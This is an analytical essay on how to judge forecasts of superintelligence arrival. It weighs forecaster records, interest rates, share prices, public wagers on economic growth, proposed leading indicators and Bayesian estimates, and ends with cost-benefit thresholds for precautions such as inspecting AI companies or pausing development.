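Only part of the advantage should carry over. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems are all mathematics, so someone who expected AI to become good at mathematics would have beaten the crowd three times with one insight. Hinton was right that neural networks would become powerful but badly wrong about radiologists' jobs. The superforecasters who missed the progress in mathematics were right that the economy would barely change.

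But that last success deserves little credit. Someone who predicted every year from 1946 that the Soviet Union would survive the year would have been right 45 times before being wrong in 1991. A record of correctly predicting no change therefore shows almost nothing about whether a forecaster could see a change coming.

Forecasters' records are strong evidence against the popular claim that AI forecasts are always hype, because most forecasts of capability and revenue since early 2025 were too low. The claim has more support on jobs and growth, where the bold predictions have mostly failed.

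### What forecasters expect now

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they made the dates much earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up its own development by an amount that the *AI 2027* scenario did not reach until five months later.

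Other forecasters published new estimates in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives the progress in mathematics as a major reason for a change of mind. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an estimate as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

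| Who and when | What they expect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | An AI company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
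| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo, 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
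| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Of these, only the survey covers many researchers, but it is three years old. The newer survey's forecast for the Millennium problem, made in December 2024, was off by 28 years, which is a reason not to rely on the 2047 figure.

The AI Futures Project and Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If an observer accepts Christiano's one in three chance but thinks there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, their estimate should be 25%.

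### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast is for AI that takes over AI research, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is for AI that takes over all work, so the 13-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree. Patel asked both for the probability of the same event, AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. One said about 20% and the other said over 50%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

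The same adjustment works for some of the other forecasts. Erdil's 20%, spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, comes to about 10% in the coming year. Christiano gives about 33% for a similar event in the same year, and the AI Futures Project gives 35–65% for the 13 months or so to the end of 2027. Matching the definitions turns a gap of decades into a range from about 10% to 65%. Erdil attributes the remaining disagreement mainly to whether better AI could keep finding big improvements with a fixed amount of computing power.

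Forecast dates are later when transformation is defined by economic growth. In the 2025 conversation at Epoch AI, Erdil expected that growth would take about 35 years to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Matthew Barnett, then a colleague, expected 10 to 15 years. Barnett was also only 70–80% sure that an AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would ever raise growth above 30% a year. A person can therefore expect very capable AI soon but economic transformation much later.

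Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, also said in 2025 that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, or around 2055. Erdil now gives a median of 2040 for full automation, which is harder because it includes physical work. That moves Erdil's timeline at least 15 years earlier in under two years.

Definitions can't fully explain why the survey's median date for full automation of labour is 69 years later than its median date for machines outperforming humans at every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption and asked when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues also note that changing the wording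 can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Many respondents seem not to have had a firm date in mind, so an observer should treat either median as a very rough impression.

### Who becomes an expert and who gets quoted

Expecting superintelligence is a good reason to work on it. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 programmers expect superintelligence soon. Half of them take jobs in AI, compared with 5% of the other 9,000. The field then has 950 experts, and 500 of them expect superintelligence soon, even though only one programmer in ten did before choosing a job.

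An observer can't simply discard experts' opinions, because experts also change their minds in response to evidence they see on the job. Opinions that moved against a person's earlier view are more useful, since self-selection can't explain them. Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and Erdil has been moving his dates earlier for years. Where people work doesn't predict their answer very well either, since Christiano is on the board of one leading AI company and Erdil works at another.

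The media also influence which views the public hears. A forecaster who expects AI to outperform everyone next year makes a better podcast guest than one who expects steady progress, and so does a critic who calls the idea a fantasy. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would make the kind of mathematical advance it has since made, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Moderate views get less coverage, so the public debate looks more polarised than informed opinion is.

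Experts also learn from each other, and this was unusually clear in November 2026. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in response five days later. On 13 November Patel cited the assessment as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, and thanked Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with the essay. Patel's interview with Christiano came out on 16 November. The next day the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to a recent shift towards shorter timelines. Mowshowitz gathered many of these updates on 18 November and described them as reactions to METR's report.

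Suppose each of the five opinions published after METR's report would justify a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if reached independently. Together they would raise an estimate from 12% to 51%. If all five only repeated METR, their combined ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate would rise to 17%. The right estimate is somewhere in between, because some of the five people had other reasons, such as the progress in mathematics, and each had at least judged METR's work to be sound. Mowshowitz thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting much the same thing.

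One team can also make a single source look like several by using it in more than one method. Lifland and colleagues used half a dozen methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for when AI would take over AI research. Several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports, so an error in those would shift most of the dates in the same direction. An observer can trace experts' beliefs back to the oldest piece of evidence their arguments share, and count it once.

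### What interest rates imply

Unlike podcast guests, investors lose money if they are wrong. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that *real interest rates* (interest rates minus inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People save because they expect an extra dollar to be useful later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save, and would sooner borrow and spend now. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises until the two balance. A standard formula in economics expresses this as:

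real interest rate = impatience + (γ × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. With γ at 1, impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate would be 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%.

Nobody is certain that transformation is coming, so a better calculation weights each possible future by its probability. If the real interest rate is 2%, a bond that pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, costs $82 today. If AI were going to make people's spending grow by 30% a year instead of 2% in the second half of the decade, people who expected to be that rich would value the same bond at only about $24 today. If everyone were going to be dead by the time it paid out, it would be worth nothing. Investors who gave the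 rich future a 12% chance and ordinary growth an 88% chance would pay 88% of $82 plus 12% of $24, or about $75, which means a real interest rate of 2.9%.

| Chance of transformation within ten years | Interest rate if it makes everyone rich | Interest rate if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 12% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 9.3% |

In 2025 the US government's ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid about 2% a year above inflation, which is historically normal. On these assumptions, most investors clearly did not give transformation a 50% chance. But going from a 3% chance to a 12% chance raises the rate by at most about one percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates that much. Ordinary interest rates would be an even worse guide because they rise with inflation, which *Nvidia Stock Has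 Now Fallen Far Below When Jensen Huang Was First Fired* (Tangermann, 2026) describes as one of investors' worries in November 2026. The yield on inflation-protected bonds, which the US Treasury publishes daily, avoids that problem.

Low rates also reflect only what investors believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who has a better forecast can profit from it. If the rate rose from 2% to 6.5%, the $82 bond would fall to about $53, and someone who had bet against such bonds would make a lot of money. This argument is strong when many well-funded traders understand the issue. But a trader who was right about 2030 could run out of money in 2028 while waiting for others to agree, and no one would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction. Investors may also have made the same mistake as the superforecasters and the AI researchers.

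Expecting superintelligence might not raise rates as much as the formula implies. Workers who think AI will take their wages might save as much as they can while they still have jobs, which would push rates down. If most of the new wealth went to a few owners, the average saver would not expect to be rich. Rates could also rise for other reasons, such as AI companies borrowing heavily to build data centres for an ordinary business boom. Low real rates are therefore modest evidence against superintelligence being near, and a sudden rise would be weak evidence for it until other causes are ruled out.

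### What AI share prices imply

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, despite strong results. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

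Investors were reacting to other news, none of which is much evidence about how quickly AI is improving. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November in a scandal. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, US shares had their best day since April 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, reports that the market was still $5 trillion below its peak. Two days later Nvidia fell again, to about $142, below its price when Huang left. Bomey (2026), in *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*, notes that AI shares were falling while the economy looked healthy. Tangermann adds that investors feared tighter rules on AI after candidates from both parties campaigned against it and won.

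Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November, looks more encouraging for people who expect superintelligence, but its gain was roughly normal for a new listing. Its shares closed about 17% above their offer price while the wider market fell by about 2%, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. Banks usually set the offer price low enough to attract buyers, and since 1980 newly listed US shares have gained an average of nearly a fifth on their first day.

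Superintelligence could also push AI share prices up or down. It might bring enormous profits, but a government might seize them, competitors might catch up, or AI might kill the shareholders. The higher interest rates that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish predict would make distant profits worth less today. Prices could also be high without superintelligence, because the normal-technology view allows for large and profitable AI businesses. If Nvidia's share price doubles or halves next year, an observer should check for changes in its orders, its management and the law before revising any estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

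## Design tests and bets that can separate the views

Share prices and interest rates move for too many reasons to be strong evidence about how near superintelligence is. For a clearer answer, an observer can decide in advance which results would support which view, as two people must do before they bet on the question.

### What makes a good test

In a good test, one result is likely if a view is right and unlikely if it is wrong. Suppose the test is whether AI can choose research directions as well as top researchers by the end of 2028. Say AI has a 50% chance of passing if superintelligence is near (by the end of 2036) and a 5% chance if it isn't. If we started with a 12% chance that superintelligence is near, a pass would raise it to 58% and a fail would lower it to 7%.

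Whoever designs a test has to fix the threshold and the date beforehand. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. According to one, the pattern holds if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and a break is more likely if AI overwhelms them within months. The idea is sensible, but Makrehchi doesn't choose a statistic or a deadline, or define "overwhelmed", so two people could agree to this test and both claim to have won.

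Both sides also have to trust the measure, and the answer has to come early enough to affect decisions. A *leading indicator* should move before the event it predicts, while a *lagging indicator* moves afterwards. Building permits go up before construction jobs do, and unemployment often keeps rising after a recession has ended. If superintelligence is coming, AI research should speed up before it arrives. Economic growth should speed up later, because companies can't use superintelligence until it exists.

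Unfortunately, the lagging indicators are much better measured. Governments have published GDP figures for decades, but there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research. This is partly why the best-known bets about AI are about the economy.

### DeBoer's 17 conditions

In February 2026 the writer and AI sceptic Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be basically normal three years later. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer as saying that he used economic statistics because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep redefining terms like AGI.

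DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions were true on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them all. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money, and the price of a bet shows how likely traders think it is to pay out. Another of its markets, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, prices each condition separately. These are five of them:

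| Condition | Traders' estimate of the chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| No occupational category has lost half or more of its jobs | 71% |
| Output per hour has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years | 78% |
| GDP is between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026, after inflation | 86% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |

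In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer explains that it was hard to find thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not cross. US unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic, so a limit of 15% would have been too low. But wide limits let a lot of disruption count as normal. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking the GDP condition, although such a boom would almost certainly break the condition on output per hour.

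The condition about occupations has the opposite problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 22 major groups and about 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. Losing half the jobs in a major group would be a national upheaval. But if detailed occupations count, deBoer could lose the bet because AI had replaced half of the country's interpreters and translators, even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed.

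### Why the market gave deBoer a 61% chance

If each of the 17 conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9^17, or 17%. Multiplying Manifold's actual prices gives about 8%. Yet traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning, and Kling put it at about 60%.

The multiplication is wrong because the conditions are correlated. A depression that put a fifth of workers out of a job would also hit share prices, profits and GDP. Imagine 100 futures, of which ten contain an upheaval caused by AI, war or a financial crisis. Each condition has only a 20% chance of holding in those ten, but a 98% chance in the 90 calm futures. Any single condition then holds in about 90 of the 100 futures, just as before. But all 17 hold in 71% of the calm futures (0.98^17), or about 64 of the 100. Most of the failures happen in the same few futures, so fewer futures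 contain any failure.

All the conditions together can't be more likely to hold than the least likely one, so the market could consistently have given deBoer at most a 71% chance of winning. The two markets together imply that the occupations condition would fail in about three-quarters of the cases where he loses (29 out of 39), so much of his risk came from that one loosely worded condition.

### Alexander's reply

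In an answer quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), Alexander gave a median date for AGI in the early 2030s and said large economic effects might take a few years more. Alexander therefore offered to make the same bet for 2036. In an 18 February interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called this a familiar retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two had not agreed on a bet by then.

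The accusation would be fair against someone who had predicted mass unemployment by 2029, but Alexander's published estimates are consistent with the reply. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance that it will by 2034. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of being able to. If the two estimates are independent, there is about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AI reaches that level by 2027 and is doing half of those jobs within the following three years.

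Alexander should therefore expect a fairly normal economy in February 2029 too, which makes the wager a poor test of their disagreement. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 12% chance that superintelligence is near, and that all 17 conditions have a 50% chance of holding if it is and a 63% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that they hold is then about 61%, the same as the market's estimate. The observer's 12% should fall to about 10% if deBoer wins and rise to about 16% if he loses.

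### Moll and MacAskill's bet on growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on a much more precise bet, and three other people joined them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At an ordinary 2% a year, that much growth takes about seven years. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's.

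The two sides closed several loopholes. GDP per person has to be 15% above its previous peak, not just 15% above its level a year earlier. Otherwise, if it fell from 100 to 85 in a recession, a recovery to 100 would count as growth of almost 18%. They also specified which official data series to use and what happens if the figure is very close to 15%. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

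At odds of 4 to 1, someone who stakes $1 on fast growth wins $4, so the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, and people made rich by an AI boom would value an extra dollar less, as in the interest-rate formula. If p is the chance of fast growth and v is the value of a dollar in that world compared with an ordinary one, the bet breaks even when:

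p × 4 × v = (1 − p) × 1, or p = 1/(1 + 4v)

The break-even chance is one in three if v is one half, and one in two if v is a quarter. The same calculation applies to the sceptics, who would be paying out in a world where money mattered less to them. If v is one half for everybody, Moll's side should favour these odds if they put the chance anywhere below one in three. The terms describe 20% as the implied probability, but both sides could accept these odds without anyone believing the chance is 20%.

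MacAskill's case is more complicated, because any winnings go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. By the time growth reaches 15%, a donation might be too late to help, or more useful than ever. For bettors who want the money themselves, the sceptic could pay first, so that the believer can spend the money before the boom, and get back a larger sum in 2034 if growth stays ordinary.

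Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine. The bet separates the views because people who expect superintelligence and then rapid transformation should think fast growth fairly likely by 2033, while those who hold the other two views should not. But the threshold is so high that Moll would still win if the economy grew 14% a year for five years, nearly doubling. If growth stays ordinary, the bet won't settle until early 2034.

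### Caplan and Karnofsky's bet

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects something dramatic but is unsure whether it will be good or bad. They made a bet, which Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world economy is at least four times or at most half its 2024 size. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

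The bet breaks even if Karnofsky's chance of winning is one in six. The economy would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would be only 1.8 times as large. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period.

Because the bet includes both extremes, an AI catastrophe doesn't count as a win for the sceptic, whereas it could in Moll and MacAskill's bet. But a nuclear war that halved the world economy would also count against the sceptic, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Caplan has promised to include production that official statistics might miss, such as anything AI systems build in space for their own purposes. That makes the measure more complete but also more subjective, and Caplan is the judge. Karnofsky trusts him to be fair, but people who don't know Caplan might prefer a published data series.

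One reader joked that the economy might end up at 3.99 times its 2024 size, just short of the bet's threshold of 4. Caplan would win, but he would have been badly wrong about AI, unless something else had caused the growth. Bettors need an exact threshold to know who pays, but an observer should learn almost as much from 3.99 as from 4.

### What bets on the economy miss

Superintelligence could arrive while the economy still looks normal. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that faster growth is an effect of better AI and may come years after it. The most capable systems might at first be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth using to advise a political faction but not to staff a call centre.

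Kokotajlo is most concerned about the point at which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI disaster. That point could come before economic growth speeds up. He compares this to European colonisation. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, but it does show that power can shift long before economic growth speeds up.

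Alexander's estimates have the same implication. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will be smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields four years after it can do most knowledge work, but will take ten years from that same point to be doing half of all knowledge work. If superintelligence arrived in 2031 and the US economy grew by only 4% in 2033 because governments restricted its use, Moll would win the bet in early 2034, about three years after superintelligence arrived.

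### Four leading indicators

In their common-ground essay in Asterisk, the six writers called for measures that could distinguish their two futures in advance, and said they were working on some. An earlier attempt, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, listed signs that AGI might be only a few years away, including widespread use of AI agents and progress on tasks without clear right answers. Most were supposed to appear by 2026. They were good signs to watch, but most had no numerical threshold, so people can still argue about whether they have appeared.

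The table suggests four indicators, with a deadline of the end of 2028. The thresholds are examples, and an observer could reasonably choose others.

| Indicator and threshold | Near-superintelligence view | Normal-technology view | Gradualist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research acceleration:** outside evaluators find that a leading company's AI has improved at five times the pre-October 2025 pace for a year | Reached: expected. Missed: counts against it | Reached: compatible, as deployment could still be slow. Missed: expected | Reached: hard to explain. Missed: expected |
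| **Month-long projects:** AI completes 16 of 20 new projects that took professionals a month each, without help | Reached: expected. Missed: counts strongly against it | Reached: compatible. Missed: expected | Reached: expected. Missed: counts slightly against it |
| **Judgment without fast feedback:** AI's research plans turn out at least as well as those of leading researchers | Reached: expected. Missed: counts against it | Reached: counts strongly against it. Missed: expected | Reached: earlier than expected. Missed: expected |
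| **Everyday reliability:** an AI agent completes 300 errands in a row on ordinary websites without a serious mistake | Reached: expected. Missed: compatible | Reached: earlier than expected. Missed: expected | Reached: expected. Missed: compatible |

METR currently estimates that research at Anthropic has accelerated by a factor of about two. A factor of five would be much harder to explain without a strong feedback loop. If AI caused all of that fivefold acceleration, the earlier formula for the loop would give a k of 0.8, close to the value of 1 at which successive gains stop shrinking.

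But extra chips could also raise the pace, and so could training models on the benchmarks that measure it. Companies may overstate or understate their progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could serve as cross-checks. One is how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach the same score, which helps to separate better algorithms from extra chips. Others include the number of human researchers, computing's share of research spending, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Any one measure could mislead. For instance, computing's share would also rise if chips became more expensive. But a company would find it harder to fake all of them at once.

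We would learn more if AI missed the end-of-2028 target for month-long projects than if it met it. If AI can already do half of week-long tasks, and the length of tasks it can do half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it should manage half of month-long tasks by about the middle of 2027. If its success rate also falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it should manage 80% of them by spring 2028. Missing the target would therefore mean the trend had slowed.

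*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites the research writer Nathan Witkin, who thinks METR's graph contains too many compounding errors to support any meaningful conclusion. That seems too strong, since ErnestScribbler's recalculation barely changed the doubling time. Witkin's criticism is still a good reason to count finished projects instead of reading a number off a curve. A company could game this test too, by choosing projects with unusually complete instructions or by reporting only the best of 100 attempts. The evaluators should choose the projects themselves, keep them unpublished, and set the budget and number of attempts in advance.

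Judgment is the most useful of the four indicators for separating the views, and the hardest to measure. Experts could compare pairs of research plans, one by AI and one by a leading researcher, without knowing which was which. They might still recognise the AI's writing style or be impressed by its polish, so an editor should first rewrite all the plans in the same style. Somebody then has to carry the plans out, because a plan that experts like may not work. If that takes a year, the AI has to write its plans in 2027. The test also needs many pairs of plans, because with only 40, an AI exactly as good as the researchers could easily win anywhere from 14 to 26 comparisons by luck.

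Whether AI becomes reliable at everyday tasks mainly tests the normal-technology view. According to Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team thinks that within ten years, and plausibly within five, AI will stop making absurd mistakes on errands such as booking flights, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take much longer. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

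The test needs many errands to catch rare failures. An agent that fails on 1% of errands would complete 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A company could improve its agent's record by training it on particular websites or by paying people to correct its mistakes behind the scenes. Websites might also add special pages for AI agents, which would make the errands easier without making the AI better. To guard against this, testers could buy the product as ordinary customers, choose the errands after its release, and limit the agent to the pages that people use.

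## Combine the evidence and decide how to act

The best tests may not give an answer until the end of 2028. Companies and governments have to make decisions before then, so they need an estimate based on existing evidence.

Two hypothetical observers, both reasonable, have followed all of this evidence. One is sympathetic to the view that superintelligence is near, and the other is sceptical. Both start from the 12% prior for superintelligence by the end of 2036 and update it with Bayes' rule, multiplying odds of 12 to 88 by a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence. Their ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

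| Evidence | Sympathetic ratio | Estimate so far | Sceptical ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 12% | | 12% |
| Ordinary products | 0.9 | 11% | 0.6 | 8% |
| Economic figures | 1 | 11% | 0.9 | 7% |
| Benchmarks and real-work tests | 2.5 | 23% | 1.25 | 8% |
| Company evidence | 3 | 48% | 1.2 | 10% |
| Forecasters | 2 | 65% | 1.25 | 12% |

The sympathetic observer's ratios multiply to 13.5 (0.9 × 1 × 2.5 × 3 × 2), which brings the odds to 162 to 88, a probability of 65%. The sceptic's ratios multiply to about 1.01, so the sceptic's probability stays at 12% after all five kinds of evidence.

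Both observers can defend these numbers. The sympathetic observer thinks the 2026 proofs would be surprising if superintelligence were decades away, and sees the doubled pace at Anthropic as an early sign of recursive self-improvement. The sceptic points out that no model met Epoch AI's standard on any real task. The sceptic also thinks a useful tool would speed up AI research whether or not superintelligence was near, and gives less weight to reports from companies with products to sell.

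Replacing the sceptic's ratios with the other observer's, one at a time, shows which inputs matter most. Replacing the ratio for company evidence raises the sceptic's estimate from 12% to 26%. The same change raises it to 22% for benchmarks and real-work tests, 18% for forecasters, 17% for products and only 13% for economic figures. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from benchmarks and real-work tests and from company evidence, which is the hardest input for outsiders to check.

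### Counting the same evidence twice

The sympathetic observer's 65% is too high, even by that observer's own standards. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are related only through whether superintelligence is near, but they also depend on one another. The main measurement in METR's report on Anthropic comes from benchmark scores, and the report then led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. One rise in benchmark scores can therefore appear three times in the table.

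Readers can easily mistake related evidence for independent evidence. Williams cites METR's time horizons, METR's report on Anthropic and the forecasters' record within two paragraphs when arguing that superintelligence should be taken seriously. Each is worth citing, but a reader who treats them as three separate discoveries will overestimate the strength of the case.

An observer can avoid counting overlapping evidence twice by asking how likely each new piece was, *given what they already knew*. Suppose a jump in benchmark scores is 50% likely if superintelligence is near and 20% likely if it isn't, a ratio of 2.5. For someone who hasn't heard about the scores, a report that a company's models are improving faster is 60% likely if superintelligence is near and 20% likely if it isn't, a ratio of 3. For someone who has, the report is much less surprising and might be 90% likely if superintelligence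 is near and 60% likely if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5. The two pieces of evidence together have a ratio of 3.75 (2.5 × 1.5), not the 7.5 (2.5 × 3) that comes from treating them as independent.

The next table applies this correction to both observers.

| Evidence | Sympathetic ratio | Sceptical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Economic figures, given the products | 1 | 1 |
| Benchmarks and real-work tests | 2.5 | 1.25 |
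| Company evidence, given the tests | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Forecasters, given all of the above | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| All ratios multiplied | 4.05 | 0.87 |
| **Final estimate** | **36%** | **11%** |

The sceptic had also double-counted evidence by treating ordinary products and ordinary productivity figures as independent. Both will look ordinary if people mostly use AI for drafting and summarising, so the figures add almost nothing to what the products already show.

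How much to correct for overlap in the evidence is a judgement. If the tests, company evidence and forecasters all reflected the same underlying evidence, the sympathetic observer should count only the strongest ratio, 3, and would end at 27%. If they were fully independent, the observer would end at 65%. Someone who thinks Patel and Christiano had good reasons of their own could defend a figure well above 36%.

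### Why the answer should be a range

Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the estimate. Nobody can tell from the evidence whether a ratio should be 1.5 or 1.8. Yet multiplying all five of the sympathetic observer's ratios by 1.2 would raise the estimate from 36% to 58%, and dividing them by 1.2 would lower it to 18%. The same changes would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 23% or lower it to about 5%.

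The prior matters just as much.

| Starting probability | Sympathetic estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 3% |
| 12% | 36% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 46% |

A sympathetic observer who starts at 3% ends up at 11%, and so does a sceptic who starts at 12%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability while disagreeing about where to start and how much weight to give the evidence.

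For someone who starts at 12%, a fair summary of the chance of superintelligence by 2036 would be "somewhere between 5% and 60%". That range is wide, but it excludes both the view that superintelligence by then is practically certain and the view that it is a fantasy.

The estimate also needs a date and a definition. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected self-improvement to take off within "2 - 10 years", and two years calls for very different preparations than ten. Suppose the sympathetic observer puts half of the 36% before the end of 2030, while the sceptic spreads the 11% evenly over the ten years. Suppose also that the sympathetic observer thinks rapid transformation has a 70% chance of following superintelligence, and the sceptic thinks it has a 30% chance.

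| Event | Sympathetic estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI by the end of 2036 | At least 36% | At least 11% |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2036 | 36% | 11% |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2030 | 18% | 4% |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2036, then rapid transformation | 25% | 3% |

A headline could truthfully give the sceptic's view as 3% or 11%, depending on the question.

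### When a precaution is worth its cost

A decision often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if superintelligence arrived. If p is the probability that it arrives, the precaution prevents an average loss of p × L. It is worth taking when that is more than it costs:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the precaution only makes a disaster less likely, L is the size of the disaster multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

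Outside inspection of AI companies is a cheap precaution. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little over half a year of one person's work, so four such assessments a year at each of ten companies would take about 21 person-years annually. A generous budget would be $1 billion over ten years, including the companies' own costs. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and that if superintelligence arrives, the inspections make a disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. Then L is $100 billion and the threshold is 1%. Both observers should pay for the inspections, and so should anyone who puts the probability of superintelligence at 2%.

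Suppose a long international pause in developing the most capable AI would cost $5 trillion in lost growth and make the same disaster 20 percentage points less likely. Then L is $20 trillion and the threshold is 25%, so the sympathetic observer should favour the pause and the sceptic should oppose it.

But the case for a pause depends at least as much on the other inputs. If the pause reduced the risk by only 10 points, the threshold would be 50% and both observers should oppose it. If the disaster were human extinction, many people would value the loss at far more than a year's output. If the loss were valued at $1,000 trillion, the threshold would fall to 2.5% and both should favour the pause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports placing a high value on the loss. In its model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid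 even small risks of extinction.

That planner can remove the risk, but a real government may not be able to. If careful companies obeyed a pause while careless ones carried on in secret, the pause could make disaster more likely. If it did, no probability of superintelligence would be high enough to justify it.

### What sceptics should concede

Williams finds no decisive objection to the view that superintelligence is imminent, and argues that sceptics therefore have to allow that it may be right. If it is, the consequences would be enormous, so the possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making", even for people who think it unlikely.

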